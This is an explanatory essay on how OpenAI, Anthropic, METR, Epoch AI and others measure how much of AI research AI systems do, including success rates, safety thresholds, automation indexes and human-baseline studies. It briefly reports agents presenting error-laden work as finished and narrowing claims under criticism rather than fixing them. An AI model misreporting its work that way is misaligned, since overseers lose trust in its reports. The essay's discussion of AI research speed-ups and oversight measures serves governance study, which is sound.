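Much of the evidence in the September post is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the 90th percentile exceeded $7,000. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

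Agents also ran for a total of 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents busy for a little over six hours has used 3.1 of them. Because the measure is based on time rather than results, an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday or more to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise treats the number as an indication of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

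Output also rose. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is some of the more telling, because fixing a colleague's broken setup is a reasonable task for an intern, and researchers apparently took many of these problems to agents instead.

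None of this tests the definition directly. The closest test is how often agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, sorted by how long a person would need. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and excluded uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But the longest tasks the post discusses would take a person four to eight hours, one-sixth to one-third as long as a task of three working days, and more than half of the successes on them needed human intervention.

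The definition allows for human direction, so the interventions do not contradict it. The figure doesn't measure how much help the agents needed, since one intervention might be a person changing their mind about a chart's format and another might rescue the whole project. It is also a share of the successful tasks only, so it doesn't count the tasks that failed despite help.

#### The November update

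In November 2026, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents complete tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A month after OpenAI declared the intern target met, agents working alone still failed at about two out of three tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

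A rough calculation shows how much the definition depends on human direction. Suppose a three-day project consists of three one-day tasks, and an agent has an independent 35% chance of completing each. It would finish the project without help about 4% of the time (0.35³). If a researcher checked the work every evening and had the agent redo whatever had failed, the agent would be far more likely to finish. The real odds could be higher or lower, because the parts of a project are rarely independent.

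Success rates also varied widely by type of work. Some of the rates below come from OpenAI's report, and the others from an account of it by the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
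| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Task length may explain part of the spread, since answering a question usually takes less time than building an environment. Still, an employer would not expect an intern who is good at watching a training run to fail two times out of three at starting one. According to iXBT, OpenAI also cautioned that the trend over time does not reflect better models alone, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. The rates understate the improvement if researchers delegated more ambitious tasks, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

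Agents rarely supplied the ideas. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote. According to iXBT, researchers who worked on post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in pre-training, the first and largest stage, had developed some ideas jointly with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Another specialist claimed to be still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but doubted this would last.

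In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. In a separate question about giving up headcount instead, the median answer was 40%. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work the agents present as finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct.

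OpenAI's data therefore support only a weaker claim, that its agents do many well-defined research tasks of up to a day, with help on a large share of the longer ones. The company has not published a success rate for tasks that take several days, which is the part of the definition that separates an intern from a useful coding tool.

#### Who did the grading

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. An outside evaluator could have fixed the tasks and the passing score in October 2025, before anybody knew the results. Without one, OpenAI was free in September 2026 to choose a definition that its systems already met.

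OpenAI disclosed more than it had to, including figures that weaken its case, and it called its measurements preliminary. It also did not present the milestone simply as good news. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki published an essay at the same time that called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. A claim of rapid progress supports that argument and also helps sell the product, so not all of the company's interests favour caution in making it.

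### How far agents get without help

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam draws a much more sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's September chart. He notes that even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. He estimates that they reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July's result was about the same as the seven-month average. On a well-known benchmark of software tasks, the best AI systems had reached 80% success on tasks of three hours or more. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest.

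Naam repeated the exercise with the November data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He got 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and about nine minutes for a similar chart from Google.

His reading of the chart is fair, but the 16-minute figure depends heavily on the 80% criterion. OpenAI's October rates of unaided success were 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that the rate is 50% at roughly two hours. The same agents can therefore have a reach of 16 minutes if they have to succeed 80% of the time, or about two hours if they have to succeed half the time. Part of the gap with the benchmark also comes from whose working times are estimated. Naam acknowledges that the benchmark uses the times of generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might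 be up to ten times faster. Also, when a researcher interrupts an agent, no one can find out whether it would have succeeded alone.

A more serious objection is that agents may greatly speed up research without finishing much of it alone. The economics writer Noah Smith, who had published Naam's first essay on his blog, set it against two opposing views in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from hopeless to brilliant in about three years, so today's short tasks would be a poor guide to the near future. The other view comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do and had investigated Anthropic with unusual access to internal data.

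METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered the most informative evidence from the public version.

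Even so, the finding is compatible with Naam's, because Naam's figures are about replacing researchers and METR's are about speeding up their work. The title "research intern" covers both. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. An agent that needs a correction every hour is a poor substitute for a researcher, but ten such agents can make one researcher much more productive.

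### Job ranks as safety thresholds

AI labs want to know when AI can do AI research because that could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI have used job ranks to describe the point at which this ability becomes dangerous, Anthropic in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Job rank | What the AI must do |
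|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2024) | Entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Fully automate the job |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Mid-career research engineer | Help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had such an engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Superhuman research scientist | Fully automate AI research, as shown by such an agent or by a lasting fivefold speed-up over 2024 |

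OpenAI's High threshold may be easier to reach than Anthropic's, even though it refers to a mid-career engineer and Anthropic's refers to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's threshold requires a system to automate the whole job, including the parts it does worst. OpenAI's requires the effect of a good assistant, which a system can have by doing a few things extremely well and leaving the rest to the researcher. Because AI systems' abilities are so uneven, they could reach OpenAI's threshold years earlier.

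The job titles also don't show whether OpenAI's research intern is above or below the High threshold. An intern ranks below a mid-career engineer, but several tireless interns per researcher might have a larger effect than one engineer. OpenAI's September post mentions the Preparedness Framework only in connection with Astra's cyber capabilities, so the announcement of an intern is not a finding about the self-improvement threshold.

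Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In its Risk Report that month, the company asked whether its models could fully automate the activities needed for research and development in key domains, a broader question than whether AI could replace one junior employee. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other domains. The policy also has a threshold based on the pace of AI progress, "dramatic acceleration", rather than on a job. After METR's autumn investigation, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already. This was her own reading of the policy, not a decision by the company.

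A threshold for pace avoids the ambiguities of job titles, but it gives less warning. Evaluators can test whether a model can do a job before the company starts using the model, but they can measure a faster pace only once it has begun.

### Anthropic's staff survey

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, could replace an entry-level researcher. It had used automated tests before, but by early 2026 its models scored close to the maximum on most of them.

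The central question was whether the model could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, Anthropic's grade for entry-level researchers, within three months and with modest improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven respondents chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

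METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's most important criticism is that the lowest answer option was "less than 50%", so sixteen people who each saw a 45% chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who saw a 1% chance. A company trying to establish that a risk is very low needs to distinguish between the two.

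METR also considered the survey biased towards reassuring answers, though it rated these problems as minor:

- Its opening told respondents that it was a main input for ruling a safety level in or out, and the key question stood under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, who might have felt some pressure to revise them. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure.
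- Sixteen responses are few.

More fundamentally, METR doubted that employees can judge such things at all. Its randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it sceptical of self-reported productivity, and guessing what a new model could do with a better harness is even harder.

One of the five people Anthropic contacted never gave a direct answer to the question, and Anthropic counted this as a "no". METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, and left it out of an updated version only because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen participants put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

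METR objected to the argument as well as the data. It argued that even if no model could replace a junior researcher, progress could still become dangerously fast if AI took over all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR's autumn findings seemed to partly support this objection.

Nevertheless, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. For future surveys, it recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%". METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

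The conclusion applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The survey method will also become less useful as models improve, because respondents' disagreements about what the job includes will matter more. Anthropic expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous".

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Independent researchers have tried a more direct test, which they call a shadow evaluation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent cannot find the answer on the internet or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

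They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ from what it was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, a budget for graphics processors, and access to the open web.

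The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. People intervened only to patch a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. This surprised most of the twelve collaborators who had made predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

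The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 (reject) and the other 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no signal of that type could work, which one grader called "a huge leap".

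Both agents also spent less than half of their budget for model use, although their own AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts. They responded to criticism by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both manuscripts exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's failure. The new agent found a realistic dataset, which the first had mostly worked without, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days and also contributed nothing new.

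Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the manuscripts and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or the ability to abandon an early conclusion.

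The results are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern. Kirgis and colleagues set open-ended questions and gave the agents almost no direction, whereas OpenAI's definition requires well-defined tasks and a person in charge. An agent that can do all the engineering but can't tell when an idea is worth keeping roughly fits that definition. The experiment comes closer to testing the 2028 target, and the agents fell well short of it.

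But it does not show which human rank they match, because no humans were tested under the same conditions. The original authors had worked for months and used far more computing power. Most human interns would probably also fail to produce a NeurIPS paper in six days without a supervisor, and many PhD students might too.

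## Scales of how much of the work AI does

No single job title fits an AI system that can do all the engineering for a research paper but can't tell which idea to keep. Evaluators can instead split the job into tasks and rate how much of each task AI does. Economists usually study automation this way. Their standard source is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks each involves.

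### Epoch AI's task list

O\*NET is too coarse for AI research. Its closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, proposes a finer list. It divides the work of a leading AI company's researchers into six categories that follow the research cycle, and then into more than sixty tasks.

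The fourth category, "Run", covers training runs and the operation of finished models. It has three parts:

- monitoring training and test runs, and getting them back on course when something goes wrong
- keeping large computer clusters healthy and busy
- keeping the systems that serve users stable

The researchers split a task if AI might automate two parts of it at very different times. They made especially fine distinctions where a task requires research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will acquire that taste.

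Epoch AI hopes the list will improve forecasts. Forecasters often extrapolate from what is easy to measure, such as computing power or scores on software tests. With a task list, they could see which parts of a researcher's job a rising score covers.

### Six levels of automation

Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how much they thought current AI systems automated it. The table below applies their rubric to one task, dealing with a fault in a training run. (The examples are invented.)

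| Level | AI's part in the task | A fault in a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Not used | None | An engineer finds and fixes the fault alone |
| 1. Marginal | Occasionally convenient, but changes nothing about how people work | She asks AI what an error message means |
| 2. Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | AI searches the logs for likely causes, and she investigates them |
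| 3. Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI tests the causes she picks and writes a repair, and she decides what to try next |
| 4. Leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds the fault and prepares a repair, which she approves |
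| 5. Autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI repairs the fault overnight, and she reads about it in the morning |

The levels are ordinal, so a move from 3 to 4 need not be as large as a move from 2 to 3. They mostly describe independence, one of the three things that job titles combine. The rubric doesn't include a success rate or a measure of difficulty. The line between levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as close direction, which is vague, as it is in OpenAI's definition of a research intern. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and suggests that other researchers develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks.

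### Anthropic's research automation index

Anthropic adopted the rubric three months later to measure its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, presents a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, the procedure had four steps:

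1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records for July 2026, including messages on the office chat service Slack.
2. It grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 were tasks at the finest level of detail.
3. Its Claude model investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned the automation levels.

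In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and none was at "autonomous". Campbell (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the 90% includes the 26%, so about two thirds of the work was at "collaborates" exactly, with people still making the decisions. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* is easier to misread because it says Claude leads 26% and "also" collaborates on about 90%.

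The absence of any autonomous work may partly reflect a strict definition. Epoch AI's level 5 allows a little human involvement, but Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, requires the AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution entirely on its own.

The index also measures use, not ability. If a company requires a person to approve every change to its code, tasks that involve such changes will stay at level 4 however good the model is. Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if AI companies agree to slow down. Google DeepMind's levels of AGI instead rate a system by what it could do, even if nobody deploys it.

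#### Checks on the ratings

In Anthropic's procedure, one Claude model gathered the evidence about Claude's work and another graded it. A separate judge prevents a model from grading its own findings, but two Claude models may share blind spots. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies.

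Most of the work is rated "collaborates", one level below "leads", so a judge that rated one in ten of those tasks a level too high would add about seven percentage points to the 26%. Written records may also favour AI, because an agent logs everything it does, whereas a researcher who abandons a bad idea may leave no record of it. Human raters could test for both problems by grading a random sample of the tasks without seeing the judge's answers.

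The sampled tasks come from July, which also weakens the comparison with February. If Anthropic rated earlier months against the same list, it left out any work that its staff had stopped doing by July.

Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor the index. The closest outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not who did the work. METR found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, which is consistent with an index that has most of the work at "collaborates" but does not confirm the 26% figure.

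On the day METR published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its speed "in the coming weeks". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. Naam, who based his estimates of what agents can do on data from OpenAI and Google, complained that Anthropic had not released data of the same detail and quality.

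### How weights change the share

Saying that AI leads 26% of the work requires a rule for weighting tasks of different sizes. The accounts by Mint and by Raj in *AI is now building AI* give the percentages but not the weights, and different weights can change the result completely.

The invented project below has ten tasks. The hours are how long each task would take a person without AI, the cost includes computing power, and the importance points are a manager's judgement. Each column adds up to 100.

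| Task | Level | Hours | Cost | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | 1 | 5 | 1 | 25 |
| Review earlier work | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Design the experiment | 2 | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Write the code | 4 | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| Prepare the data | 4 | 15 | 4 | 10 |
| Launch the training run | 3 | 5 | 70 | 5 |
| Monitor the run | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Analyse the results | 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Decide whether to trust them | 2 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
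| Write the report | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

AI leads four of the ten tasks. The next table shows what share of the project that represents.

| Weight | "Leads" or above | "Collaborates" or above |
|---|---|---|
| Every task equal | 40% | 70% |
| Hours | 60% | 80% |
| Cost | 15% | 95% |
| Importance | 30% | 50% |

A company could truthfully report that AI leads 60% of this project or 15% of it, depending on how it weights the tasks. Weighting by cost gives the lowest share at the "leads" cut-off and the highest at the lower cut-off, because one expensive task sits at level 3, just below "leads". If AI moved up one level on that task, the cost-weighted share at "leads" would rise from 15% to 85%.

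Equal weights make the result depend on how finely the designers divide the work. Splitting "write the code" into five smaller tasks, all at level 4, would raise the unweighted share from 40% to 57% without any change in what AI does.

Weighting by hours requires choosing whose hours to count. If AI cuts the human time on the four tasks it leads from 60 hours to 6, people spend 46 hours on the whole project. Measured by those 46 hours, AI leads only 13% of the project, so this version of the index would fall as AI got better.

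In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic estimated how much of each job in other occupations Claude could perform, weighting tasks by their importance to the job and by Claude's success rate. Including success rates changed the estimates for some jobs. A similar adjustment to the automation index would separate tasks that AI leads reliably from those it leads but often fails.

The measured share of work also depends on the unit of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. That figure includes code whether or not a person specified each step, so the share of work at "leads" could be much lower.

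### The work left to people

Weights also affect how significant a high share is, because the tasks AI doesn't lead can delay all the others. In the example, AI leads tasks that make up 60 of the 100 hours. Even if those tasks took no time, people would still have 40 hours of work, so the project could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If a share p of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

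overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 10, the project is about 2.2 times as fast. If the tasks AI leads were 100 times as fast instead of 10, the project would be only about 2.5 times as fast. The formula assumes that the tasks follow one another and that AI doesn't speed up the remaining work. But AI would probably also speed up the tasks at levels 2 and 3, so the real gain could be larger.

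The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has reached this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same problem outside engineering. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their work week to read everything their agents wrote.

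Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. It also reports that "meta-work", the work of setting up, directing and supervising AI, rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. A task list written before the agents arrived would have missed most of this work.

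### Work that only AI would do

Lists of human tasks can also leave out work that people would never have started. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, which is 8,000 hours at 2,000 working hours a year. If ten engineers did all their other work that month by hand, about 1,700 hours in total, AI's share of the team's output would still be more than 80% on an index weighted by human hours, even though AI would have replaced none of the work the engineers were already doing.

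A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects generally that the "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes what a company works on. Epoch AI also recognises that the work itself may change. Human researchers write memos to summarise findings for colleagues, but AI systems might exchange results in some other way, so a memo-writing task could remain at a low level without slowing anything down. AI might even advance through research that looks nothing like today's, and a list based on human jobs would then miss the most important work.

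### Automation and expertise

A high automation level does not imply a high capability tier. AI could format every chart in a laboratory without human involvement, which is level 5, and still be unable to judge whether any of the charts supported the conclusion. Inferring expertise from automation levels also requires knowing how hard the tasks are and how good the results were.

Anthropic's June post describes how its employees' assignments change with experience, which gives a rough guide to difficulty. New staff carry out tasks that others have specified, such as repairing a broken button. More experienced staff get a goal, such as investigating a slow network, and find their own method. The most senior staff decide which problems the team should work on. Anthropic said in June that Claude could often work out the method but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. Evaluators could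 publish a separate automation level for each kind of assignment. A rise in the level for senior assignments would be much better evidence of expertise than a rise in the overall share of work automated.

Quality also needs its own test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

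### Measurements to set beside the index

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader set of measurements six months before Anthropic published its index, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. They consider no single number sufficient, partly because they want to know both how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it. Several of their proposals would fill gaps in an automation index.

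| Measurement | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Where human work still holds up the rest |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Whether AI improves results, without relying on staff impressions |
| Number of researchers, and capital's share of research spending | Whether the company is replacing labour with computing power |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI is taking over the choices that matter most |
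| Reviews of past oversight | How many of AI's errors got past human checks |
| Distribution of computing power | Which kinds of research are growing |

Some of these are easy to collect because a company already knows its headcount and spending. Reviews of past oversight would take the most effort. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare automation in safety research with automation in research that makes models more capable. A single index can rise because of either, but the consequences would be very different if AI sped up only capabilities research.

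AI companies have begun to publish figures on the resources they put into safety research. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work, though it warned that safety research often needs more human effort than computing power. OpenAI measured staff time instead and found that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

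If a measurement would reveal trade secrets, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share it only with auditors or governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. They also recommend interpreting the measurements together. For example, they would see possible cause for serious concern if AI's part in high-stakes decisions grew while the number of defects found in its research work also rose.

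## How AI is tested against professionals

An automation index measures how much of the work AI does, but not whether a professional would have done it better. To find out, evaluators give people and AI systems the same work and compare the results. Many of these comparisons have basic faults. In a 2025 review cited by Romero and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different questions for people and AI systems, and results with no margin of error.

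Three large studies have tested AI against professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared the two on office work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on projects that freelancers had completed for pay. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had AI compete with debaters and fundraisers.

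### The steps of a human baseline study

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a professional and check that their recruits qualify. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management responsibility. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Those who passed had an average of 14 years of experience. Mazeika and colleagues looked for verified accounts on the freelance platform Upwork, where their 358 recruits had worked an average of 2,341 hours.

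These checks establish experience, which isn't quite the same as skill. Hackenburg and colleagues tested skill directly for one of their groups by running a four-round tournament in which 1,154 members of the public tried to persuade strangers. They invited about the top tenth to compete with AI. Holding several rounds helped because some people win a single round by luck.

Pay affects how hard people try. If a careless answer earns as much as a good one, an AI system may outperform people because they made little effort, even if they are just as capable. Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary crowd workers £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140, and offered a top prize of £1,000 in each of the more skilled groups. Debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation that rose with their success relative to AI and averaged £8 to £10. Mazeika and colleagues mostly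 bought work that freelancers had already done, so the freelancers' incentive had been the original fee.

People and AI should do the same tasks with the same help. For Burnell and colleagues, this means the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. Exactly equal conditions are hard to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to prevent human debaters from passing off AI-written text as their own, a risk in any online study of this kind. But this also stopped the debaters from pasting in answers they had prepared.

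Whether AI or human experts do better can depend on the time limit. On RE-Bench in 2024, AI agents beat human experts over two hours but lost to them over 32. Newer agents do not always use extra time well either. The Claude agents that wrote research papers for Kirgis and colleagues left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Evaluators can give AI systems and professionals equal hours, give them equal budgets, or let each work as it normally would. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update on the Remote Labor Index, takes roughly the third approach. Agents get up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours.

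Grading is blind if the graders don't know which work came from a person. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but didn't change the style, so graders may still have recognized some models. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Grading for the Remote Labor Index wasn't blind, because the graders saw the freelancer's work labelled as the reference.

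Researchers also need to check whether graders agree with each other. On GDPval, expert graders agreed 71% of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but almost all the AI work in that first round was unacceptable. Two graders who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time, so the figure doesn't show that graders would agree on borderline work. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex.

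The results should be reported with a margin of error. The best agent in that round completed six of 240 projects (2.5%), and the two runners-up completed five each, a difference that chance could produce. By a standard calculation, the leader's true success rate could have been from about 1% to 5%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, lists what a company should publish about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications and scores, how the company recruited them, the testing conditions, and any important differences from the AI's test. A company that describes its baseline as "expert" also has to name the participants' fields of expertise. If it has no human baseline, it should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

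### Exams as evidence of professional level

Many claims about "PhD-level" AI rest on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its designers call the questions "Google-proof" because skilled people from other fields mostly get them wrong even with access to the web. The experts who set the human baseline had a doctorate in the relevant subject or were working towards one, and they averaged about 70% on the Diamond subset. The best models in Romero and colleagues' comparison had already passed that average and come within 15 points of a perfect score, so GPQA leaves little room to measure how much better their successors are.

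The experts averaged 70%. A doctorate covers a narrow part of a subject, so a chemist who works on plastics may struggle with a question about enzymes. A system that scores 70% therefore matches people with doctoral training who were often answering questions outside their own speciality.

Passing GPQA shows that a system can answer short, self-contained science questions with one correct answer about as well as these experts. Choosing a research question, running an experiment and noticing that a result looks wrong take up much more of a doctorate, and the test includes none of them. In breadth, however, the models are ahead of any PhD holder, because hardly anyone could reach expert level in all three sciences. (Whether exam questions measure the same ability in a machine as in a person is a separate problem.)

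An AI's ranking on a professional exam also depends on who else took the exam. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored near the top of the candidates on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. The researcher Eric Martínez later pointed out that the comparison relied on people who sat the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and people who retake the exam tend to score lower than candidates as a whole.

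The same GPT-4 score gave a lower percentile among July candidates, a lower one still among first-time takers, and the lowest among those who passed, the group closest to practising lawyers. GPT-4 also ranked lower on the essays than on the exam as a whole, and the essays resemble legal work more than the multiple-choice questions do.

### GDPval

GDPval tests AI on samples of real work instead of exam questions. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals based each task on their own work. They supplied a request, usually with reference files, and their own finished product, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of the tasks and based their main results on these.

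A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, from 2025, with graders rating 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports newer scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

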